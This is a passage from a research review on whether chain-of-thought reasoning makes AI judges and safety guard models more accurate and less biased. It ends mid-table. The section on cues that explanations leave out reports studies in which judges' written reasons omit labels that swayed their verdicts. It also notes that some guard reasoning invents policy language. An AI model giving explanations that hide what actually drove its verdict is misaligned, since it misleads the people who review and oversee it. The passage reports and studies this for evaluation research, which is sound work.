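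Liu and colleagues were more sceptical, concluding that long chains of thought do not do much for a general reward model. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes very long chains, on 300 RewardBench items, and it scored below a 236-billion-parameter model that they had trained on example judgments. But only the second model had been trained specifically as a judge, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length.

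### Reasoning effort in judging proofs

Changing the effort setting of a single model is a cleaner test. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) did this with two models on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 attempted proofs of 30 olympiad-style problems. Human experts had graded each proof from 0 to 7. The judge read the problem, a correct reference solution and the attempted proof, and gave a score of 0, 1, 6 or 7. The main measure was how often the judge and the expert agreed on whether the proof passed, meaning it scored at least 6.

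Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 200 proofs at two effort settings. At its default, it used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof and agreed with the experts 84.0% of the time. At high effort, it used about 10,400 tokens per proof and agreed at the same rate, while the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten of the 200 verdicts changed, with no net effect on agreement. That many changes gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way on the difference, so high effort could still help or hurt slightly.

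For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreement with the experts rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. Grayzel measured this on a different set of 200 proofs, so the levels for the two models are not directly comparable. The 72% is a weak result because most of the proofs were failures. The pass counts Grayzel reports for the rest of the benchmark imply that a judge that failed every proof in this sample would have agreed with the experts 68.5% of the time, only 3.5 points less than GPT-OSS-120B at minimal effort.

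Grayzel says that raising effort improves accuracy for some models but not others. Two models are weak evidence for this, and their settings covered different ranges. GPT-OSS went from minimal reasoning to the most it would do, while Gemini started at 2,400 tokens. Both results would follow if accuracy rose steeply over the first couple of thousand tokens and then levelled off. Testing Gemini below its default, or GPT-OSS at settings in between, could show whether the models really differ.

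The scoring may also have limited what Gemini could gain. An expert can give a 4 or 5 to a mostly correct proof with a gap, but the judges had to round such a proof down to 1 or up to 6, which is a pass. In one part of the study, three cheaper models judged all 1,000 proofs, and all three passed the same 45 proofs that the experts had failed, 32 of them with a 4 or 5. Grayzel then had GPT-5.5, a stronger model, regrade 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, and it agreed with the experts on 22 and with the judges on 18. Its explanations often depended on standards, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. More thought about the mathematics does not settle such questions. The benchmark includes a marking scheme for each problem that might settle them, but Grayzel did not give the schemes to the judges.

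The reference solution probably also reduced the need for reasoning. Without one, a judge checking a proof would have to work out more for itself, and higher effort might then help even a strong model.

GPT-OSS at its highest effort judged 200 proofs for $0.32, less than a twentieth of the price of Gemini at its default effort, with no measurable loss in agreement. In this comparison, raising the effort of a cheap model was better value than paying for a strong one.

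Grayzel also ran three cheap judges three times each on the same 200 proofs, which directly tests voting. The table shows percentage agreement with the experts. The first column is the average of the three runs, the second uses their majority vote, and the third passes a proof only if all three runs passed it.

| Judge | Single run | Majority of three | All three must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
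| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.8 | 90.1 | 89.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.5 | 82.4 | 84.9 |

Majority voting added about a point or less. Requiring a unanimous pass did more for GPT-OSS and Gemma because both tend to be too lenient. On the full benchmark, GPT-OSS passed 89% of the proofs that experts had passed, but experts had failed 28% of the proofs it passed. A stricter rule offsets that leniency, while a majority vote preserves it. To choose the rule, a developer needs some expert grades that show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict.

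A majority vote among the three models agreed with the experts on 86.3% of the full benchmark, slightly less than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did alone (87.3%). Grayzel chose the models partly because voting could in principle cancel their separate biases, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too harsh on average and Gemma too generous.

### Routing pairs to the thinking mode

If thinking changes only some verdicts, a developer can save compute by using it only where it is likely to change the verdict. Letting the judge decide works poorly, since the Qwen3 judges almost always used thinking when it was optional. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a separate router, RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing), which decides for each pair whether the judge should think.

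The router's task is to make the judge right as often as possible while keeping the average cost within a budget C. A judgment without thinking costs 1. If thinking costs k times as much and the router uses it on a share q of the pairs, then

average cost = 1 + q(k − 1) ≤ C

For the 4B judge, k was about 6.3, so a budget of 2 allows thinking on 19% of pairs and a budget of 4 on 57%. The actual shares can differ because thinking takes much longer on some pairs than on others.

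To train the router, Zhang and colleagues had each judge evaluate 40,000 labelled pairs in both modes and recorded whether it was right and how many tokens it used. An embedding model converts the prompt and the two responses into lists of numbers, and a small neural network uses these to decide on the mode. In training, the algorithm puts a price λ on compute, raising it when the router overspends and lowering it when there is budget to spare. Leaving out one refinement, the best router would choose thinking with probability

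P(think) = σ((expected gain in accuracy − λ × extra cost) / β)

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula and β controls how much randomness remains in the choice.

The refinement is meant for cases where the router is used on different kinds of pairs from those in its training data. The algorithm gives more weight to training pairs that the judge got wrong, about 2.7 times as much in the main tests. It can also give more weight to pairs that need more thinking. In one experiment, the researchers trained routers on safety prompts, which need relatively little thinking, and tested them on pairs that needed more. The version that emphasised pairs needing more thinking stayed within its budget of 2, but it was less accurate than versions without that emphasis, which risked exceeding the budget.

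On held-out pairs of the same kind as the training data, RACER matched or often exceeded the accuracy of constant thinking with about half the compute. Skipping thinking can improve accuracy because thinking turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones. On RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, with a budget of 4, RACER averaged 72.2% with the 1.7B judge, 85.8% with the 4B and 90.0% with the 8B. The best of three existing routing methods scored 0.6 to 1.1 points lower, although it used less compute in two of the three cases.

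The router preserved less of the benefit of thinking when thinking took more compute. It kept most of the 4B judge's gain on an average budget of 3.4. For the 1.7B judge, k was 19, so the same budget allowed thinking on only about one pair in six, and accuracy was about six points lower than with constant thinking. These comparisons are rough. The 8B judge scored about two points higher with the router than with constant thinking, and the two averages may weight the benchmarks differently.

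The compute figures include the judge's tokens but not the embedding model, which has 4 billion parameters and processes every pair. Running it takes little compute compared with generating a long chain of thought, but it is more than twice the size of the smallest judge it supported.

### Reasoning when quick answers disagree

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that needs no router. A model gives five quick answers with varied sampling settings. If at least four agree, the method uses that answer. Otherwise, the model writes several chains of thought, and a small scoring model picks the best one.

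The savings are smaller than Xue and colleagues state in their text. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 58% of the problems needed no chain of thought, and they write that this cut the time per problem by 62% and the computation by 49%. But in their own measurements, the time fell by 35%, from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, and the computation fell by 33%, from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion operations. The 49% is apparently the increase from 15.7 to 23.4. The results also need some caution because the same accuracy, 78.4%, appears for three different experiments.

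These savings also seem to come from solving mathematics problems, not from judging answers to them. As a judge, the 32B version scored 91.5% on RewardBench, 79.2% on RM-Bench and 74.3% on RMB. RM-R1, which reasons every time, performed about as well at the same size when built from an ordinary Qwen model. But Xue and colleagues do not report how often their model skipped reasoning on those benchmarks.

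Agreement is probably a weaker signal in pairwise judging than in mathematics, because a pairwise verdict has only two possible values, whereas five wrong answers to a mathematics problem will often all differ. A judge guessing at random would give the same verdict at least four times out of five on 37.5% of items. Systematic error is a bigger problem. On an item where each quick verdict has only a 20% chance of being right, at least four of the five will agree 74% of the time, nearly always on the wrong response. The method would then skip the reasoning on most of the items that need it.

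### Whether a judge can think too long

None of these experiments shows a judge getting clearly worse as its reasoning gets longer. RRM improved with a higher limit. Gemini's agreement with the experts stayed the same at four times the length, and its scores on the other measures fell by amounts well within chance. Zhang and colleagues found cases where thinking led to a wrong verdict, such as the tuning fork question, but they compared thinking with no thinking, so these cases do not show that a shorter chain would have avoided the mistake. Some indirect evidence that reasoning can reduce accuracy comes from question answering, where Xue and colleagues' model solved 75.2% of the MATH problems when it had to reason about every one and 78.4% when it could skip the reasoning.

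Measuring how reasoning length affects a judge's accuracy requires varying the length on the same items. Comparing short and long chains after the fact would confuse length with difficulty, because thinking models tend to write more about harder items and would get more of those wrong at any length. The Gemini test did vary length on the same items, but it used problems with a reference solution. On an open-ended task, a judge that keeps looking for differences between two good responses may start to give weight to trivial ones, and none of these studies varied reasoning length on open-ended tasks alone.

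## Tests of bias in thinking and non-thinking judges

A judge can pick the right response because it found an error in the other one, or because the right response happened to come first or cite an expert. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases, so bias tests change something that should not matter and check whether the verdict changes. In the most direct comparison, thinking made a small judge's verdicts more consistent. Results for other models are mixed, and most of the tests do not separate bias from random variation in verdicts.

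### Six cues and one small judge

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced CALM, a benchmark of bias tests. A judge compares two responses, the researchers add a cue or swap their order, and the judge compares them again. Consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same.

Jayarao and colleagues built on this method to test Qwen3-4B with thinking off and on, using 1,000 pairs from RewardBench and six changes:

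- Order: they swapped the two responses.
- Majority: they added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one assistant.
- Identity: they attributed a response to Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert.
- Group: they gave an assistant a demographic identity, such as a gender or race.
- Distraction: they added an irrelevant detail, such as that an assistant volunteers at an animal shelter.
- Length: they had another model pad the rejected response, using only pairs with verifiable answers.

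The table shows consistency in per cent, first with thinking off and then on. The average also includes Safety.

| Cue | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 83.36 / 91.27 | 95.25 / 95.25 | 72.81 / 80.04 | 76.44 / 96.40 |
| Majority | 86.55 / 91.77 | 92.16 / 93.43 | 79.24 / 84.42 | 84.45 / 95.50 |
| Identity | 91.20 / 93.24 | 97.74 / 96.94 | 85.68 / 83.69 | 86.52 / 96.62 |
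| Group | 87.80 / 93.19 | 95.54 / 95.41 | 79.27 / 87.87 | 84.04 / 95.60 |
| Distraction | 89.19 / 93.76 | 94.70 / 95.37 | 84.10 / 89.07 | 84.42 / 96.60 |
| Length | 73.86 / 83.48 | – | 59.45 / 71.89 | 88.28 / 95.06 |

Jayarao and colleagues write that thinking helped under every bias and in every category. The averages support this, but consistency in Chat barely changed, and in Chat Hard it fell by two points under identity cues. If the sample had the same mix as RewardBench, Chat Hard supplied only about 150 pairs, so the fall could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the Reasoning category. Without it, average consistency under identity cues would have fallen from 92.8% to 92.1%.

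### Consistent but wrong

A judge that always chose the longer response would be perfectly consistent when the order changed, and often wrong. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how common such stable errors are. When a judge sees a pair in both orders and contradicts itself, it is right once and wrong once. Therefore

share wrong in both orders = (1 − accuracy) − (1 − consistency) / 2

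With thinking on, this share fell from about 26% to 11% in Chat Hard and from 11% to 2% in Reasoning. In Safety, consistency rose from 88.9% to 93.4%, but the share fell only from 10% to 9%, so most of the stable errors remained. This would be expected if the judge did not know the benchmark's policy on refusals. The shares are estimates because the accuracy figures cover all of RewardBench, while the consistency figures cover only a sample.

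### Verdicts that would have changed anyway

Qwen3-4B sampled its words at random, so some of these verdicts would have changed without any cue, but Jayarao and colleagues do not report how many. In Reasoning with thinking off, consistency was 84 to 84.5% under the majority, group and distraction cues. A distracting remark about an animal shelter should sway a judge less than a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer, so the near-identical figures suggest that many of these changes came from the judge's own inconsistency. Thinking may have raised consistency mainly by letting the judge work out the answer.

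Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, corrected for this by sending every original prompt twice. Their measure of bias is

excess = consistency on a plain repeat − consistency after the cue

Correcting for how often a judge changes its verdict on a plain repeat matters because, on pairs from preference datasets, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the same verdict only 90.7% of the time. Consistency of about 91% after a cue would therefore be no sign of bias in that judge.

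Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of CALM's tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Swapping the order of the responses changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 beyond chance in the older judges, and at most 6 in the newer ones. Emotional tone and invented citations still affected the newer judges' verdicts. Padding the better response made all five less likely to choose it, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored padded responses. The length test on Qwen3-4B padded only the rejected response, so a judge biased against long answers would look robust on it.

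The two generations differ in much more than thinking, so the decline in order bias cannot be attributed to thinking. A closer comparison is between Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote a short explanation before its verdict, and two models built on it that return a probability for each response and write no text. Claims about what the majority thought changed 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for Qwen3.8-27B, and 26 and 27 for the other two. Lukassen and colleagues caution that the extra training or the different form of the request might explain the gap.

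### Other pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning judges

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with related non-reasoning models. The pairs were DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, from the same family, and R1-70b with Llama 3.3, the model that was trained on R1's reasoning to make R1-70b. The researchers added a claim that a majority or an authority supported the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same, averaged over four datasets, with the non-reasoning model first.

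| Cue | Material | Llama 3.3 / R1-70b | DeepSeek-V3 / R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Preferences | 60.8 / 67.3 | 66.5 / 76.5 |
| Majority | Factual | 75.8 / 60.8 | 80.5 / 87.5 |
| Authority | Preferences | 93.5 / 83.3 | 91.3 / 89.5 |
| Authority | Factual | 55.3 / 39.0 | 54.8 / 79.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist bias better on factual questions but not on preferences. Their figures support the first claim only for R1, since R1-70b did worse than Llama on factual questions with both cues. The figures also conflict with the second claim, because both reasoning models were better at resisting a claimed majority on preferences. The factual items were exam questions with ten options, so the models were answering questions rather than judging responses. R1 knew far more of the answers, which probably explains much of its advantage on these items.

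The results for R1-70b are also unstable. Its accuracy on the mathematics questions before any cue ranged from 37% to 57% across the study's four tests, so some of its verdicts probably changed for reasons other than the cue.

Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models favour the last option. V3, which is not a reasoning model, favoured it more than R1 did, so thinking is probably not the cause. Averaged over the preference datasets, V3 was right 55% of the time when the better response came first and 89% when it came last, a gap of 34 points, compared with 11 points for R1. Inserting a phrase that imitates deliberation ("wait, wait, wait... let me think about it") between the options moved the DeepSeek models further towards the later one. The researchers suggest that the models treat earlier text as reasoning and later text as the conclusion.

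On one preference dataset, R1's accuracy fell from 63% to 50% when it was told that a majority backed a particular answer, which was always the wrong one. Adding five worked examples of unbiased judging raised its accuracy to 75%, 12 points higher than without the majority claim. An ideal remedy would only have restored the original accuracy, so the examples may have taught R1 to pick whatever answer the majority rejected.

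Newer tests outside pairwise judging also give mixed results on whether thinking reduces bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) paired reasoning and non-reasoning models from four families on tasks that test for cognitive biases, with thinking limits from 0 to 8,192 tokens. The reasoning model was not less biased in any family, and no model's bias reliably shrank as it thought for longer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the instant and thinking modes of five frontier models. Thinking made moral verdicts less dependent on people's demographic details for three models and more dependent for none. Average thinking ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Neither paper directly tests Xiong and colleagues' suggestion that more thinking may amplify the biases of larger judges, but their results don't support it.

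### Deciding legal disputes after hearing advocates

A judge should sometimes change its verdict in response to a good argument, but never because it is told that a majority favors one side. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much the quality of the advocates affects a model's decisions in legal disputes. The study used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model configurations acted as judges, in ten pairs with a higher and a lower reasoning setting. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the lower setting still allowed some thinking.

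The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of advocacy would let each advocate win half the time. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of n trials, then

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

which runs from 0 to 0.5. An advocate that wins 75% of the time gives a value of 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges ranged from 0.08 to about 0.20.

Reasoning had no clear overall effect on how easily models were persuaded. Suttle and Lillis tested each pair twice, once with advocates who had seen a summary of the real arguments and once with advocates who had not. In these 20 comparisons, the reasoning version was easier to persuade in ten, harder in nine and equal in one. Among the three large closed models, the version that reasoned more was harder to persuade in five of six comparisons. The only statistically significant difference was for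 GPT-5-nano, which was easier to persuade when it reasoned more.

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5-nano had the lowest persuadability score of all, 0.08, but this did not reflect a consistent view of the law, because reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed 58% of its verdicts, compared with 31% with medium reasoning. A judge that cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one also scores low on persuadability, so more reasoning can make a judge both better and more persuadable.

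The order test does not generally support the result from Qwen3-4B. The reasoning version changed its verdict more often in seven of the ten pairs, less often in two and equally often in one. Most of the differences were a few points, with little more than a hundred trials per judge, so they could be due to chance.

Some of the reversals could also be chance. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its higher setting gave its more common verdict on a dispute 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs would disagree in 8% to 15% of cases, depending on how the uncertainty is spread over the disputes. Reversing the order changed 11% of its verdicts, which chance could explain. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, two runs would disagree in 6% to 11% of cases, but reversing the order changed 26% of verdicts, which points to a real effect.

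Suttle and Lillis also gave each judge a one-sided argument against the verdict it had reached alone. The reasoning version changed its verdict less often in 19 of 30 comparisons. Ten of the 30 count only the cases that changed under both of two prompts, so they are not independent of the other 20. Without them, the count is 13 of 20, which is at most a weak sign that reasoning makes a judge less likely to change its verdict in response to such arguments.

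These figures don't measure whether a judge was right to be persuaded, because the cases have no agreed answer. Two law graduates who compared the advocates' arguments agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Neither ranked GPT-4o as the weakest advocate, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive.

### Cues that explanations leave out

People could catch biased verdicts by reading a judge's written reasoning if it included whatever had influenced the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether it does, using GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash as judges. The models compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, with invented labels for who wrote each text and when.

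On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time with the labels swapped. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a person and the second to a language model, and 61% of the time with the labels swapped. The explanations never mentioned the labels, citing instead qualities such as clarity and completeness.

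Preferring a recent answer to a factual question is sometimes reasonable, and the prompt did not tell the judges to ignore the labels. But an explanation that leaves out the date is misleading if the date changed the verdict.

A follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The judges again rarely mentioned the labels, except that on factual questions Gemma-3-27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%. Swapping the dates still shifted these two judges' choices by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning a cue did not stop it from affecting them. On stories, the shifts were almost as large (31 and 29 points), but the mentions fell to 0% and 5%.

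In *The Silent Judge*, the judges gave their reasons only after the verdict. A chain of thought that comes before the verdict can influence it, and the cue is sometimes visible in the chain. Wang and colleagues found cases in which R1 began with an independent assessment, then changed its criteria until they matched the claimed majority. But Marioriyad and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning models followed a hint in the prompt and rarely mentioned it. A chain of thought is useful as an argument that a reader can check, such as a count of the sevens in 50!, but it is not a reliable record of everything that affected the verdict.

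*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes testing explanations the same way as verdicts. The researcher keeps the texts fixed, changes a cue such as a label, and checks whether the verdict or the explanation changes. If swapping a label leads the judge to praise the clarity of a different answer, clarity was probably not the reason for its choice.

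## Safety moderation with and without a reasoning chain

A judge may not always need to write a reasoning chain if the chain is not a reliable record of what affected its verdict. Safety moderation is a good area to test this, because developers have trained judges for it both with and without reasoning. These judges, called guards, screen what users ask and what models reply. In the best-controlled comparison, guards trained to reason were no more accurate on standard benchmarks than guards trained to output only labels. Reasoning does seem to help when a guard must apply a complicated policy it has not seen before.

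### What a guard decides

A guard model may have to classify whether a request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response refuses or complies. These questions need separate labels because a harmful request can get a harmless refusal. The right labels depend on a policy, which the developer can write in the prompt or leave the model to infer from labelled training examples.

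A model's decision to refuse a request is separate from its judgments as a moderator. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) could usually predict whether a model would refuse from its internal state before any visible thinking. They also found that thinking reduced either compliance with harmful requests or refusal of harmless ones at the expense of the other, rather than reducing both.

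Most studies of guards report F1 rather than accuracy. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that are really harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the guard flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard with 90% precision and 75% recall has an F1 of about 82 on a scale of 0 to 100.

### The case for reasoning guards

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *GuardReasoner* that guard models that output only labels reason poorly, give no explanation and struggle with kinds of harm outside their fixed categories. To train a guard that reasons, they gave GPT-4o about 127,000 labelled examples and had it write reasoning that led to each label. They trained Llama models on this reasoning, then on cases where the guard's verdict varied between attempts.

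Their 8B guard averaged 84.1 F1 across the three tasks. GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting scored 78.6, and WildGuard, a 7B guard that gives labels without reasoning, scored 82.0. To measure the effect of reasoning, the researchers also trained label-only guards on the same source datasets. The table gives average F1 before the extra training on difficult cases.

| Base model | Labels only | With reasoning |
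|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3B | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Llama 8B | 67.5 | 83.3 |

The label-only guards got worse as they got larger, which is unusual. The 8B label-only guard scored 78.9 overall and 87.7 at detecting refusals when trained on just one of the datasets. Adding the other datasets lowered its refusal score to 56.6. This suggests a problem with how the label-only guard learned from the mixed data, so the table probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning.

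Liu and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people review labels. Three annotators read the guard's explanations for cases where it disagreed with the benchmark, and corrected labels they thought were wrong. With the corrected labels, the 8B guard's F1 on requests rose from 81.1 to 89.9. This is some evidence that the benchmarks contain errors, but the size of the rise means little. The annotators reviewed only the disagreements, so their corrections could only raise the guard's score, and its explanations may have swayed them.

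OpenAI makes a different case for reasoning in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two open guard models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. These models read the policy along with the content and reason about how it applies. A conventional classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and revise it the same day. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or changing harms, subtle cases, and developers with few labelled examples.

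In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the main test gave the guards several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The 120B guard scored 46.3% and the 20B guard 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 in thinking mode and 32.5% for the original gpt-oss-120b. The results show the value of training a model to apply policies, but because all of these models reason, the test doesn't measure what reasoning adds.

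OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard. It also warns that the safeguard models' chains of thought can contain invented content, including policy language that doesn't match the policy in the prompt. A reviewer therefore has to check the reasoning against the actual policy.

### Removing only the chain

Na ran a more careful comparison in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (June 2026). Every example in GuardReasoner's training data has both a label and a chain of reasoning. Na trained one version of a Llama 1B model on both and another on the labels alone, using the same examples and training schedule. Each version was trained three times with different random seeds.

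The tests were the 13 benchmark sets that Liu and colleagues used. Six cover harmful requests, including ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot, five cover harmful responses, and two cover refusals. Average F1 was 81.35 with the reasoning chain and 81.42 without it, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

Na's result conflicts with the table above, where reasoning added 6.3 points at the same size. The two studies report similar scores for the reasoning guard (81.0 and 81.35), but their scores for the label-only guard differ by almost seven points (74.7 and 81.42). A weak label-only baseline in the earlier study would explain the conflict.

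The comparison does not rule out some benefit from a reasoning chain. Na trained each version for one pass over the data, while the released GuardReasoner-1B had three passes and the extra training on difficult cases. The released model scored 82.05 in Na's tests, 0.6 points above the label-only model. Na also concludes that a chain does not help at 3B, but compared the 3B reasoning guard only with a different kind of model, not with a label-only version.

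Na ran the same experiment on T5, an older and smaller language model, and the reasoning chain lowered F1 from 80.0 to 73.0. Na treats this only as supporting evidence, since T5 may simply be bad at producing a verdict after a long text.

The paper also introduces LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that labels text in a single pass without generating any text. It scored 82.9 and used about a hundredth of the computation of the 1B reasoning guard. Because LeanGuard has a newer and different design, its score shows that a guard can do well on these benchmarks without reasoning, but not that removing the chain improves accuracy.

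### Whether the verdict depends on the written chain

To find out why the chain made so little difference, Na sampled several new chains from the reasoning guard for the same inputs. The majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the guard's internal state at the end of the chain, then applied it to earlier states. Average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the chain and at the end. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is usually set before it reasons, and that the chain justifies that verdict.

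Stable verdicts are weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't affect the verdict. A judge that calculates how many times 7 divides 50! may word its calculation differently each time and still get 8, because the calculation determines the answer. The internal states are stronger evidence, but an average could stay the same even if individual cases moved in opposite directions.

A more direct test compares the same guard's verdicts with and without reasoning. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this in *AdaGuard* while training a guard to decide when to reason. Whenever the guard chose to reason about a policy, they also sampled its verdict without reasoning. By the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of these cases and made a correct one wrong in about 17%.

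The verdict therefore differed in roughly 40% of the cases, although the net gain was only six points. The guard reasoned mainly about cases it predicted would be difficult, so the figure would be lower for ordinary messages, and some verdicts would have changed if the guard had simply been run again. The figure also comes from a different guard, but it shows that a chain can affect many verdicts while barely changing average accuracy.

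Na found that reasoning has a practical drawback when a guard must rarely block harmless content. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. After reasoning, the guard's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so it barely distinguished strong cases from weak ones. Wang, Zhang and Choi found the same pattern after short explanations. The different designs of the two guards may also explain part of the gap.

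### Images and text

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) extended the work to guards that also process images. ResponseGuard, a 2B guard that outputs only a label, was trained on the same data as the reasoning guard GuardReasoner-VL-3B, but with the reasoning chains removed. The table gives F1 scores, with averages that give larger test sets more weight.

| What the guard judged | ResponseGuard, labels only | GuardReasoner-VL, with reasoning |
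|---|---|---|
| Responses, text | 79.7 | 78.8 |
| Responses, with images | 71.6 | 71.2 |
| Requests, text | 77.8 | 78.7 |
| Requests, harmful-image set | 65.5 | 70.9 |
| Requests, image preference set | 82.4 | 86.5 |

The label-only guard did slightly better on responses, while the reasoning guard did better on requests, mostly because of the two image sets. The guards also differ in base model and training objective, which Na acknowledges, so this comparison, unlike the Llama experiment, does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

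Resampling the chain changed 2.5% of the reasoning guard's verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. Na suggests that the problem with images is perception, since both guards use image-reading components that stayed fixed during training. At the point of its verdict, the reasoning guard gave only about 6% of its attention to the image, compared with 47% under an even spread. But a shared limitation does not explain why one guard did better. The reasoning guard may have a better image reader, or its chain may help by describing the image in words.

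### Easy benchmarks or an easy task

Na leaves open two explanations for the text results, that moderation may not need reasoning or that the current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. The benchmarks do look easy in some respects, since LeanGuard matched the 1B reasoning guard when limited to 512 tokens of input and came within about 0.6 points after training on a quarter of the data.

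The policies are also familiar to the guards, since six of the 13 test sets come from the same four collections as the training data. A guard can learn from thousands of labels what counts as harmful in those collections, so it has little left to work out at test time. Wrong labels may also hide some of the benefit of reasoning. These benchmarks therefore provide little evidence for or against OpenAI's main argument, that reasoning helps a guard apply a policy it was not trained on.

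Testing guards on policies they have never seen could separate the two explanations. Guards with and without reasoning should do equally well if moderation does not need reasoning, but the reasoning guard should do better, especially on borderline cases and rules with exceptions, if the benchmarks are too easy. Both guards would need to see the policy, since a written safety rubric alone can improve verdicts, as it did for some Qwen3 judges on RewardBench.

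### Tests on new policies

AdaGuard comes close to this design. The researchers trained a small Gemma model to judge with or without reasoning, and kept 20 categories of content out of its training. On policies written for those categories, its F1 was 86.6 without reasoning and 88.2 with it. On established safety benchmarks, it averaged 89.8 without reasoning and 90.0 with it. The model wrote about nine times as much text when it reasoned.

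Reasoning helped more on difficult cases than the small overall gain suggests. Kazemi Rad and colleagues labeled each input-policy pair as hard or easy by how often three other models agreed on the verdict. On hard pairs, reasoning raised the Gemma model's F1 by 7 to 9 points, both before it was trained as a guard and after the first stage of that training. A second small model, from Nvidia, rose from 21.8 to 44.9 on hard pairs after full training. Scores on easy pairs barely changed. The researchers aimed for about 15% hard pairs in the training data. If the test set has a similar mix, an eight-point gain on hard pairs would add only about one point overall, so the gain could go unnoticed on a benchmark with few borderline cases.

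Other guards in the same study did not benefit. On the new policies, DynaGuard-8B scored 79.6 without a chain and 79.4 with one. The 20B gpt-oss-safeguard scored 86.7 at low reasoning effort, 86.6 at medium and 77.7 at high. This drop at high effort differs from the earlier effort experiments, in which no judge got clearly worse as it reasoned for longer. Cut-off or badly formatted answers could have caused the drop, so the longer reasoning did not necessarily lead the guard to worse verdicts.

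*LPG* (2026) tests more directly whether a guard follows the written policy. With the full policy in the prompt, Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 26.9 without thinking and 55.1 with it. The researchers then deleted only the rule that each unsafe item had broken, which made "safe" the correct verdict. The model changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases without thinking and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B had a slightly higher F1 under the full policy (56.6) but changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. It had apparently learned what unsafe content usually looks like and often ignored the rules in the prompt.

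*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more complicated policies. Each of its 1,000 conversations is judged under three policies, and the guard must list every rule that the conversation breaks. In the simplest policies, each rule stands alone. The next level adds exceptions and conditions. One privacy exception waives a rule because the user has a deadline, but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until they have legal clearance. The hardest policies express such rules in invented concepts, so that the guard cannot rely on what it already knows about safety.

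GPT-5.5 thought before answering at both its low and highest effort settings, so this test compares two amounts of reasoning and has no condition without it. On a score that also credits near-matches, the highest setting did little better than the low one when rules were independent, 5.5 points better when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 14.5 points better when they used invented concepts.

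The next table shows the percentage of cases in which each guard listed exactly the right rules. GPT-5.5 ran at its highest effort setting. In the last column, gpt-oss-safeguard judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out for it.

| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, rule by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
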